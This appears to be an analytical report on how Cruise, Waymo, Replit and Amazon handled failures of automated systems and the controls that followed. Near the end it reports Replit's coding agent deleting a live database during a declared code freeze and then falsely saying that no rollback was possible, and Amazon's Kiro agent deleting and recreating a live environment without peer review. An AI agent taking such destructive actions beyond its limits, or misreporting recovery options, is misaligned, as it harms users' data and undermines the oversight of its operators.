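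Senior leaders then decided not to change what they were telling the press. Well into the afternoon, Cruise's communications staff told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", although senior members of the team knew this was false. They also showed reporters a video that ended at the impact. The head of communications wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". When a Forbes reporter asked on 5 October about the dragging, the company chose not to answer.

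### What Cruise told each agency

With regulators, by contrast, Cruise's staff planned to play the full video for each agency and answer whatever questions came up, on the theory that the video would need no explanation. They did not plan to bring up the dragging themselves, although notes from a preparatory meeting record a company lawyer calling it the "biggest issue candidly".

| Agency | First briefing, 3 October | When it received or watched the full video |
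|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency | Video call at 10:30 a.m.; the video kept cutting out and Cruise did not mention the dragging | 3 October, 1:40 p.m. |
| DMV | Meeting at 11:30 a.m.; Cruise played a video but did not mention the dragging | 13 October, though Cruise says it also played the video on 3 October |
| CPUC | Phone call at about 12:30 p.m.; Cruise did not mention the dragging | 19 October |
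| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | Video call at 3:30 p.m.; officials noticed the movement, asked about it, and Cruise confirmed it | 3 October, during the call |

Cruise and the California DMV still disagree about how much of the video was played at the 11:30 meeting. The DMV wrote in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the later movement only from another agency. All but one of the Cruise employees who attended told Quinn Emanuel that Wood had played the full video, and some added that his internet connection had faltered. An examination of his computer did not resolve the question. When Cruise staff showed the DMV a different recording on 13 October, an official reportedly objected that this was not the video they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. This supports Cruise by suggesting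 that the officials had watched at least part of a nine-camera video on 3 October, but it does not indicate that the video had played to the end.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, and that the officials may well have been unable to see the dragging. This is the most likely explanation, although the firm heard only Cruise's side. The firm also pointed out that the dispute hardly matters, because nobody denies that Cruise's staff failed to tell the DMV about the dragging in words.

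They had later chances to do so. On 10 October the DMV asked for footage from nine cameras, starting a minute before the impact and ending when the police had the car disabled. Cruise instead prepared a nine-minute recording from six cameras that left out the angles showing the impact and the pull-over most clearly. It uploaded the full video only after DMV officials objected.

The CPUC's case depends on whether a Cruise employee offered during a phone call to show the video. He said he had, and colleagues' messages from before the dispute support him, but the CPUC's analyst declared under oath that he had not. On 19 October Cruise sent the CPUC the video with a written account, which mentioned that the car had pulled over but not that a woman was under it.

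Cruise's written reports to NHTSA are harder to excuse, because a bad connection could not have kept information out of them. Federal rules required Cruise to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report and sent it for approval to colleagues, including a lawyer who did know, but nobody added the dragging. In the second report, on 10 October, Cruise declared that there were no updates. It first disclosed the dragging in the third report, on 3 November, after GM had urged it to and California had suspended its permits.

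### Mistake or deceit

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence "does not establish" an intention to mislead regulators. It reasoned that a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would be very unlikely to have sent the video to NHTSA the same afternoon and discussed it openly with the city's police. This is a good argument against a coordinated plan, but it is weaker when applied to individuals, who may have noticed a gap and been content to leave it. According to one interviewee, a Cruise participant in the DMV meeting said afterwards that they had "dodged a bullet".

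The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. No single person was in charge of the response. Different people attended different briefings, and some had not seen the full video. Three weeks later, the chief executive, chief operating officer and chief legal officer were trying to work out what their staff had disclosed.

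Headlines such as SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) made the review seem to clear Cruise more fully than it did. Cruise and GM had commissioned it, and the lawyers interviewed no regulators. Their finding on intent also did not cover the press, to whom Cruise had repeated a statement it knew was wrong. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

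Dan Luu, a software engineer who published a condensed version of the review, thought it held a technology company to the standards of safety-critical industries. He considered the conduct it condemned normal for technology companies, and probably more open than at most of the large ones. He may well be right, but a company whose software drives cars is in a safety-critical industry, and its regulators will expect it to meet that industry's standards.

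### Two grounds for suspension

On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit with immediate effect, on two grounds. The first was that the cars were not safe for the public, because one had increased the risk of further injury by driving on with a woman underneath. The second was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by failing to disclose that movement. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced that the permit for driverless tests was also suspended, and that the suspensions had no set end. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. SiliconANGLE reported that the CPUC suspended Cruise's permits as well, though Cruise could not have used them for driverless rides without the DMV's.

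The DMV would have been right to suspend Cruise's permit over the crash alone, whatever the company had disclosed. The software misread the collision and could misread another in the same way, and it did something that an attentive human driver would not have done. Cruise's own engineering and safety staff asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record, according to Quinn Emanuel, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

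A suspension on that ground alone would probably have been much shorter, however, because Cruise could correct the fault. On 2 November, nine days after the order, Cruise told NHTSA that it had an update that would have kept the car still, and it recalled 950 driving systems to install it. But the DMV could not rely on a software update to make Cruise's next account of a crash complete. The department also needed Cruise's data and explanations to judge whether the repair worked, so the omission weakened the evidence on the first ground too. Among its conditions for restoring the permit, the department asked Cruise to explain why it had not shared complete data at first and what it had changed so that it would in future.

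The omission may also have prolonged the danger. Cruise's driverless cars, which had the same fault, carried passengers for three weeks after the crash, and the DMV spent part of that time finding out what had happened. Full disclosure might not have brought an immediate suspension, since NHTSA had the full video within a day and still took until 16 October to open an investigation. But it would have let the DMV make that decision knowing the facts.

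### Penalties and closure

Two days after the suspension, Cruise grounded its driverless cars in every city to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). Eleven employees directly or indirectly involved in the briefings left, the company cut its workforce by 24% in December, and financial penalties followed later.

| Authority | Date | Penalty | Reason |
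|---|---|---|---|
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report to a federal agency |

Cruise had first offered the CPUC $75,000, while Fortune (2024) put the possible fine at $1.5 million. NHTSA also placed the company under at least two years of closer supervision, with quarterly meetings and regular reports on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations. Cruise had by then amended its reports on four other crashes to fill gaps. The company maintained that it had reviewed this crash reasonably and in good faith, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.

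All three penalties were for what Cruise had reported or left out, not for the dragging itself. They came to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for GM. Losing the service cost far more. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. By then, Cruise had not regained its driverless permits in California.

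Given GM's reasons, the closure can't be blamed on the omission alone. Robotaxis were expensive before the crash, and GM might have given up on them anyway. But the suspension came just as Cruise was asking the DMV for permission to expand, and the company then spent more than a year without a driverless taxi service while Waymo kept its permits under the same system. Cruise fixed the software fault within weeks. The misrepresentation did more of the lasting damage, because it led to the leaders' departure and the fines and left regulators with little reason to accept Cruise's word.

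### Reporting duties since the crash

In 2023 the DMV had its own crash form with space for a narrative, but Cruise interpreted the form as applying only to cars on a testing permit. Under that interpretation, a company had to give the DMV less detail about a crash once it had received the wider permission. California closed this gap in April 2026 by adopting the rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

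Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, companies with deployed cars must send the DMV the full crash reports they owe NHTSA, by the same deadlines. The DMV can demand camera footage and other data, and can set a short deadline after a serious injury. It can now suspend or restrict a permit if any submission contains misleading information. It can also impose penalties between a warning and a full suspension, such as a smaller fleet, a smaller area, shorter hours or a return to test drivers.

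These rules would have solved only part of the problem in 2023. The DMV would have received the same federal report as NHTSA, which left out the dragging. But the omission would have been in writing, so nobody could have blamed it on an internet connection. The rules also still require sensor data to be stored for at least the 30 seconds before a collision, while the crucial footage from San Francisco covered the nine seconds after it. The DMV may ask for later footage too, but it would first have to suspect that the footage shows something relevant.

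## Waymo: permits widened area by area, then restricted on freeways

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, received permission to charge for driverless rides in the same month as Cruise and has kept it. The permission first covered San Francisco and now also covers San José, Sacramento, San Diego and parts of Los Angeles. But in November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, though they may still use ordinary streets.

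### Four approvals

For each new area, Waymo needs approval from the DMV and then from the CPUC. The DMV has to be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of a crash, injury or death. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) describes four rounds of this process.

| CPUC approval | Area added | Time from application to approval |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County | 8 months |
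| March 2024 | Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 6 weeks |
| May 2025 | More of the Peninsula, and San José | 8 weeks |
| August 2026 | More of Northern and Southern California, including Sacramento and San Diego | 6½ months |

The CPUC's commissioners decided the first application. Its staff handled later ones, and they only check "as a technical matter" whether a request fits what the commissioners have already authorised. Several opponents asked the commissioners to review the staff's March 2024 decision, and the commissioners upheld it that June.

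Every application must include a Passenger Safety Plan explaining how the company protects passengers when nobody is driving and how it handles hostile people inside or outside the car. The plan also explains how passengers find the right car, get in and out safely, contact staff during the ride and make complaints, and how all of this works for passengers with disabilities. The company must also hold the DMV's permit and insure its cars.

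When the CPUC's staff approved Waymo's latest expansion, they found that its plan met the requirements, but they did not assess how safely Waymo had driven in the areas it already served. A company could write a complete plan even after a bad year, so the CPUC's approvals are a staged permission only in a weak sense. The DMV has to judge whether the evidence from one area justifies opening the next.

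### Protests from San Diego

San Diego's public transit agency, MTS, and its taxicab committee protested against the latest application. MTS feared that stalled Waymos would block streets and trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Both expected Waymo to take work from taxi drivers. MTS also wanted cities and counties to have a say in whether the service came to them. Another 29 organisations and individuals wrote in support of the application, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the National Federation of the Blind of California.

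The CPUC's staff dismissed the protests without deciding whether the objections were right. Protesters may argue that an application contains errors or violates an earlier order, but they may not reopen a policy that the commissioners have settled. Waymo pointed out that the commissioners had already refused to give cities a veto. The staff wrote that questions about the future of taxis and local control belonged in a separate rulemaking, and that the DMV was responsible for road safety.

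This was a fair reading of the rules, but it left little scope to consider people outside the cars, such as someone on a trolley stuck behind a stalled Waymo, because a Passenger Safety Plan mainly covers Waymo's own passengers.

On 1 May 2026 the CPUC's staff asked Waymo for more information on two subjects, one of which was how it keeps riders safe when something disrupts the service. This was part of MTS's concern, though the protest may not have been the reason staff asked. Waymo described its incident response teams, the changes it makes to operations in a major disruption, and its messages to riders.

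The staff also asked about children riding alone. Account holders in California must be at least 18, but a child can still get into a car that an adult has ordered. Waymo described its age requirements at sign-up, how it detects a child in the car, what its employees do when they find one, and how it enforces its terms against the account holder. The staff found the answers responsive, received no further protests, and approved the expansion on 14 August.

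### The safety record

Waymo has much better evidence of safety than a completed plan. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo employees, covers the driving that Waymo's cars did with nobody at the wheel through January 2025. It takes Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and compares them with human crash rates for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places.

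Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers that injured someone, seriously injured someone or set off an airbag. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Those that caused an injury were 96% rarer (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those that set off an airbag were 91% rarer (76% to 98%). Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the eleven crash types the researchers compared.

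Waymo's more recent claims are consistent with this. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Potter doesn't give the mileage or the margins of error, but both percentages would have to be badly wrong for Waymo's cars to be more dangerous than human drivers on the streets where they usually drive.

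The study's results still warrant caution because Waymo's own staff did the study, using the company's mileage figures. The crash reports are public, which helps, although Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the most important fact about its crash. An average can also hide a weakness in a particular situation. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are both investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

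Waymo's published comparison has two further limits that matter more for freeways. A footnote in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), its application to the CPUC, describes the comparison as one with human drivers on surface streets, which excludes freeways. The comparison also counts only crashes, so driving past a stopped school bus, or through a row of cones into a lane where people are working, doesn't affect the figures unless the car hits something.

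Fatal crashes are so rare that even 56.7 million miles of driving provide little evidence about their rate. Human drivers in the United States have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If Waymo had no fatal crashes in 56.7 million miles, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its rate at about 5.3 per 100 million miles, more than four times the human rate. Waymo would need more than 250 million miles without a fatal crash to bring that bound down to the human rate.

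Waymo's count of zero fatal crashes is also debatable. In January 2025 a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. If that crash counts, the upper bound rises to about 8.4 per 100 million miles. The human rate includes crashes regardless of fault, so leaving this one out would make the comparison unequal, even though few people would blame the Waymo.

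Waymo has driven much further since. In January 2026 it reported more than 450,000 paid trips a week, or over two million miles a week if trips average five miles. The fleet may have passed 250 million miles by now, but only a small part of that can have been on freeways. If Waymo had driven ten million freeway miles without a fatal crash, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate there would still be 30 per 100 million miles.

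### Freeways were already in the permit

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Its California permit already allowed freeway rides. The operating domain in Waymo's application includes "freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads", all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog, but not widespread snow or ice. Apart from the map, these terms had not changed since the DMV approved them in March 2025.

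California widened Waymo's permission one area at a time, but Waymo alone decided when its cars were ready for freeways. It waited at least eight months after it could have started, which suggests that it took the decision seriously. Still, the state was controlling where the cars could drive, which mattered less than the type of road. Streets in San José are much like streets in San Francisco, but freeways have faster traffic, fewer places to stop, and road crews working close to moving cars.

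The permit's terms for weather were similarly broad and allowed driving in all rain. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came upon an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. Waymo again added a limit that the permit lacked, by changing its operations the same day and recalling its cars in May.

### Work zones in April and May

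Waymo's freeway problems began in Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, lists one incident on 11 April and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned work zones. The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the incidents on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars became aware of and responded to closures.

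On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post by one rider, who wrote that the car "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops". The rider felt "utterly helpless" and concluded that the cars were not ready for highways.

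The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes. Waymo's Safety Board, another internal body, reviewed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. The recall covered all 3,871 Waymo cars that could drive on a freeway without a person at the wheel.

Waymo owns all of its cars, and it carried out the recall between 16 and 29 June by sending new software to every one that could drive itself. The new software was better at recognising work zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when the car detected that it might be in one. It also responded better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo made it easier for its remote staff to help a car that had entered a work zone, and changed its operations so that cars would be less likely to enter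 planned ones.

Up to this point Waymo had handled the problem well. It stopped freeway driving after a day, without waiting for a regulator to act or for someone to be injured, and it gave NHTSA a dated list of the failures. Cruise, by comparison, kept its driverless cars on the road for three weeks after its crash.

Waymo's explanation of the cause was less convincing. The company wrote that its cars had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the work zone. Fixing the first fault means changing the car's priorities, and fixing the second means improving its perception. Waymo's update addressed both, which was sensible if both were present. But the "and/or" leaves it unclear how many of the thirteen incidents each fault explained, and so how anyone would know that the correction had worked.

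The recall report also states that Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, nine days after it started installing the update. Riders noticed the change later, and *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July. The next day, Barmann expected the cars to be on Bay Area freeways within days. Waymo was probably reopening freeways in steps, but the recall report doesn't describe those steps or mention any outside test of the new software.

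### The correction fails

In the autumn, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

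The following day, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, using patrol cars to slow all the traffic behind them. A Waymo tried to get past, driving briefly onto the shoulder. Potter describes footage in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down. The video spread widely.

Waymo updated its software on the day of the traffic break to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (recall notice, quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more Waymos entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed.

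| Entries into closed lanes | Waymo's response | Next entries |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April: 6 incidents in Phoenix | Freeway restrictions, then better handling of closures | 18 May |
| 18 May: 7 cars in the Bay Area | Pause, recall and new software by 29 June | October or early November |
| 1 October to 6 November: 8 incidents | Software update on 6 November | 9 November |
| 9 November: 3 cars | Nationwide pause and a further recall | None reported by 30 November |

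In Phoenix the cars drove past signs at closed ramps, while in the Bay Area in May they drove between cones. A rise in the count of failures does not prove that the cars got worse, since Waymo's fleet was growing and the June update may have prevented some entries into closed lanes. Outsiders cannot check this, because the June recall report does not give the number of freeway miles or the number of work zones the cars passed safely. But the update was meant to keep the cars out of closed lanes, and they still drove into them.

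Waymo may have had the same trouble with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed in December, the company wrote that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus but set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. All the affected cars had received an update by then. In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether that update had failed. Most of the known violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

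### An "imminent hazard"

The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, finding that driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones containing workers, vehicles and equipment. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED that the latest incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that had followed incidents on 18 May (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026).

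After the order became public on 17 November, Waymo also paused driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country, where the DMV has no authority. Until then it had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls covering a fleet that Rivers puts at 4,488 cars. One was for the closed lanes. Waymo's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways, and Rivers reported on 30 November that the company was still working on a fix. The other recall came after a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's hand signals at an intersection until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had corrected that fault by 6 November.

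The DMV let Waymo keep operating on ordinary streets, whereas Cruise had lost its whole driverless service. One reason is that Waymo's fault involved closed freeway lanes, so keeping its cars off freeways removed the danger completely. Candour probably helped too, because a regulator can restrict one part of a service only if it believes the company's account of where the problem lies. The DMV had accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, but it has not publicly accused Waymo of this.

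### Why the overall record did not help

The DMV was right to give Waymo's overall record little weight, although the company's cars had a much better crash record than human drivers. Waymo also reported no collisions or injuries in any of the eleven incidents of October and November and, according to Potter, called them "largely isolated incidents".

Most of that record came from roads other than freeways. Waymo had offered public freeway rides for only a year, in a minority of its areas, and had paused them for several weeks during that time. Freeways have no intersections, so Waymo's good results at intersections are not evidence about its freeway driving.

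The lack of injuries was also weaker evidence than it sounds. Eleven entries without an injury leave an upper bound of about 24% on the chance that the next one injures somebody. The true chance is very likely much lower, but a car at freeway speed can kill a road worker, and eleven entries were too few to show that such a death was unlikely. The incidents were also not independent, because every car in the fleet runs much the same software. When one car misreads a row of cones, the cars behind it may well do the same, as the seven entries on 18 May suggest.

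The failed correction probably mattered most. In May, the DMV could treat the cars' entries into closed lanes as a fault that Waymo had noticed and was fixing. By November, Waymo had diagnosed the fault, installed a fix in every car and returned to freeways, but the cars were driving into closed lanes again. This cast doubt on Waymo's ability to find a cause and test a repair, as well as on its cars, and a hundred million more safe miles on city streets would not have removed that doubt.

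### What Waymo has to show

Groveman told the Associated Press that the restriction will last until Waymo "demonstrates to the Department that it has taken effective corrective actions". Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. The department has not announced a timetable.

It has not announced a number either. Utah's officials did not define "consistent safety" for the AI that renews prescriptions, but a number would be fairly easy to set here because engineers can count work zones. Suppose the repaired software still entered a closed lane in one of every 1,000 work zones. It would have a 78% chance of getting through a test of 250 work zones without entering one. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 different work zones in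 a row without an entry.

Waymo can collect some of this evidence now, because it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. A specialist will take over if the car heads for the cones, so the count should include every takeover as a failure. The company could also test the new software on recordings of the 24 reported incidents. That would show whether the software handles those cases, but not whether it can handle an unfamiliar arrangement of cones and trucks.

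### Whether the permission came too early

A Waymo spokesperson described the November recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Wilkins. That description seems partly fair, because engineers can't foresee every arrangement of a work zone and some faults appear only after many miles. The DMV acted within a week of the incidents near Burlingame and on Interstate 280. It removed only the permission involved in those incidents, so Waymo's passengers kept the service that had the better record. If regulators could only grant or cancel an entire permit, they would have to either tolerate such a fault or close a service that is probably preventing injuries elsewhere.

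The rider who thought the cars weren't ready for highways also had a point. Work zones are common on freeways, and a learner who drove through cones into one would fail a driving test. Waymo's permit had covered freeways since at least March 2025, before the company had carried any member of the public on one, and the state required no separate step between city streets and freeways.

It is hard to say whether Waymo began public freeway rides too early in November 2025. Its recall report lists no work-zone entry from the first five months, so a short trial might not have revealed the fault. The evidence against resuming in the summer is stronger, because by then Waymo knew that its cars had entered closed lanes on three separate days and that its response to the first two had not prevented the third. It began to resume freeway driving while still installing the remedy.

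The DMV could have made that return conditional on a set number of safe passes through work zones with a trained specialist at the wheel. If the remaining fault was common, this test would have exposed it while the specialist was there to brake. The test might have missed a rare fault, but the DMV would at least have known how many safe passes its decision was based on.

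## Replit and Amazon: two coding-agent failures and the controls that followed

The makers and users of coding agents decide what the agents may do, mostly through settings and passwords, and no state agency issues permits. After a failure, the makers and users also decide what to change and how much to disclose. In the second half of 2025, coding agents from Replit and Amazon each deleted part of a live system. Replit responded mainly by removing its agent's ability to change live data, while Amazon added a check by a second person.

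### The deleted database

Replit runs a website where people build apps by describing what they want to an AI agent, a practice known as vibe coding. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app there. According to SaaStr, after nine days of work the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a ban on all changes, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

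The agent then wrote that it had "destroyed all database versions" and that a rollback would not work. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described the rollback feature and that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts. It also doubted that such a new app should be called "production", the industry's word for a live system. These doubts about the details are reasonable, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from a production database.

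Fortune reported that when Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked after its database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model composes an account of its own behaviour in the same way as any other text, and this one had just been wrong about the backups. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on recovery, so its claim about the backups may have been a plausible guess. Lemkin could have lost the data if he had taken that guess as final.

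### Why an instruction is not a control

A language model chooses its next action based on all the text it is given, including instructions, the rest of the conversation, code and error messages. An instruction to change nothing makes a deletion less likely, but it does not limit which commands the database accepts. Replit's agent had permission to delete data from the live database, so the database carried out its deletion command.

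An agent that follows a freeze instruction 99.9% of the time has about a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 1,000 independent commands. Writing the instruction in capital letters might raise the 99.9% a little. A read-only connection would have blocked every deletion, as read-only access would have for Summer Yue's inbox.

The latest version of Prisma's database software no longer has a command to delete a whole database. "We took away the dangerous actions entirely", the company writes. If an agent runs an update with nobody there to confirm it, the software blocks any change that would destroy data. Prisma is advertising its own product, but the design is sound, though incomplete. An agent with the database's password could bypass Prisma and send the delete command straight to the database, so the database itself has to restrict what that password allows.

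### What Replit changed

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced several fixes within about three days. The most important was to give each app two databases, a development database where the agent builds and tests, and a production database for the published app. Until then, an app on Replit had used a single database for both development and live customer data, which Lemkin had not realised.

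Replit introduced the separation on the Monday after the incident, according to Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the change applied to all new apps. For older apps, Replit did not shut down the last shared databases until 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after Lemkin lost his data.

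Replit also improved its restore points. According to Neon, which then hosted Replit's databases, Replit saved a snapshot of the code and the agent's memory at each checkpoint, along with a matching copy of the database. To preview an earlier state, it built the old code in a temporary environment connected to the old data. If the user decided to go back, the old copy of the database replaced the current one. The code and data had to be restored together because old code might not work with a database whose tables had since changed.

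Neon's system existed before the deletion, so Lemkin's trouble came more from the agent denying that there were backups than from a lack of them. Replit therefore gave the agent access to its documentation, which should make its answers about recovery more accurate. But users should still learn how to restore their data from the documentation or a person, and preferably try it once before an emergency.

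Separate databases and restore points don't enforce a code freeze, since the agent can still change the code. To address this, Masad promised a planning-only mode that would let users discuss their app with the agent without risking the code. The mode arrived about two months later, as Sawers (2025) reported in *Replit puts AI coding agents on a leash with plan mode*. Replit's *Plan Mode* described it as a way to plan "without changing your app's code or data".

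Replit's current guidance is that planning no longer needs a separate mode, and that users should "tell Replit explicitly" if they want a plan without implementation. This is convenient, but the limit again depends at least partly on the agent following an instruction. The risk is much smaller than in July 2025, because an agent that starts building too soon will be changing the development copy, which the user can roll back.

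### What the agent may do to live data now

As of December 2026, Replit's agent can read the live database but cannot change it. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent reads from a replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. To edit live records by hand, a person must open the production database and turn on editing.

The agent can still destroy live data indirectly. It may add or remove tables and columns in the development database, and when the user publishes the app, Replit makes the same structural changes to the production database. If the agent has removed a column of customers' phone numbers from the development database, publishing can delete the real numbers too. Even renaming a column deletes its data unless the user confirms that it is a rename.

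Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a migrated copy, and applies the changes only after the user approves them. The main safeguard for this route is therefore the user's review. But many people choose vibe coding because they do not know how databases work, and they may approve a change without understanding the warning. If they lose data, they can restore the database to an earlier point. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on the Core plan get seven days of history for the live database, so they need to notice the loss within a week.

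The separation also covers only databases that Replit manages. If an owner connects the app to an outside database and stores the password in Replit, what the agent can do to that data depends on the permissions attached to the password.

### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

Amazon sells a coding agent, Kiro, and uses it on its own systems. In November 2025, Amazon told its engineers in an internal memo that it did not plan to support additional AI coding tools from outside companies, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). In mid-December, customers in one region of mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, the tool they use to track their spending on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division.

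In February 2026, the Financial Times publicly revealed what had happened, citing four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system, and the agent had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set of software and resources on which the service ran. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Rebuilding from nothing is often a good way to repair a test environment, which nobody else is using, but in a live environment it leaves customers without service until the rebuilding is finished.

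Amazon replied the next day that the cause was a misconfigured role, which it described as "user error" and "not AI". It said the event had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and called the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

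The two accounts are mostly consistent. The newspaper reported that Kiro chose to make the deletion. Amazon identified the access that made it possible, and its statement did not deny that Kiro had made the change.

The newspaper's and Amazon's accounts conflict more over a second incident. The newspaper's sources described at least two outages involving Amazon's AI tools, the earlier one with its older assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened, but elsewhere in Amazon.

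### How an agent inherits access

On AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. When an engineer starts an agent under their own role, the agent's commands carry the engineer's credentials, and AWS treats them as the engineer's own. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions.

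This is easy to set up, but it gives the agent more access than the task needs. Companies often grant experienced engineers broad access because they trust those engineers to use little of it and to recognise a live system. The agent gets all of that access, with no assurance that it will show the same restraint. A company could instead give the agent its own role, such as one that can restart a service or read its logs but cannot delete an environment.

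Inherited access also undermined a check that Amazon already had. Its engineers normally need a second person's approval before making such changes, but in both incidents they did not need it, according to the Financial Times. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* explains that Kiro had its operator's permissions and that a human error had made these broader than expected. These permissions probably allowed changes to the live system without a colleague's approval. Amazon has not published its internal postmortem, so exactly how the changes bypassed approval is unclear.

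A two-person rule works because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake. If the system counts an engineer and an agent as one operator, an engineer who reads the agent's proposal is only the first of the two people the rule requires, and when the engineer lets the agent work alone, nobody has checked the change. One senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

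Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, so either someone had changed that default or the engineer had approved the deletion. The remedy for a changed default is to restrict who can change it. But an engineer who approves the deletion of a live service may have approval fatigue, which more frequent requests would make worse.

After the outage, Amazon introduced staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. Peer review could stop a deletion if a colleague has to approve each change, but not if the colleague only approves the engineer's access to the live system, because the agent could then delete things without further review.

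### Counting use before adding controls

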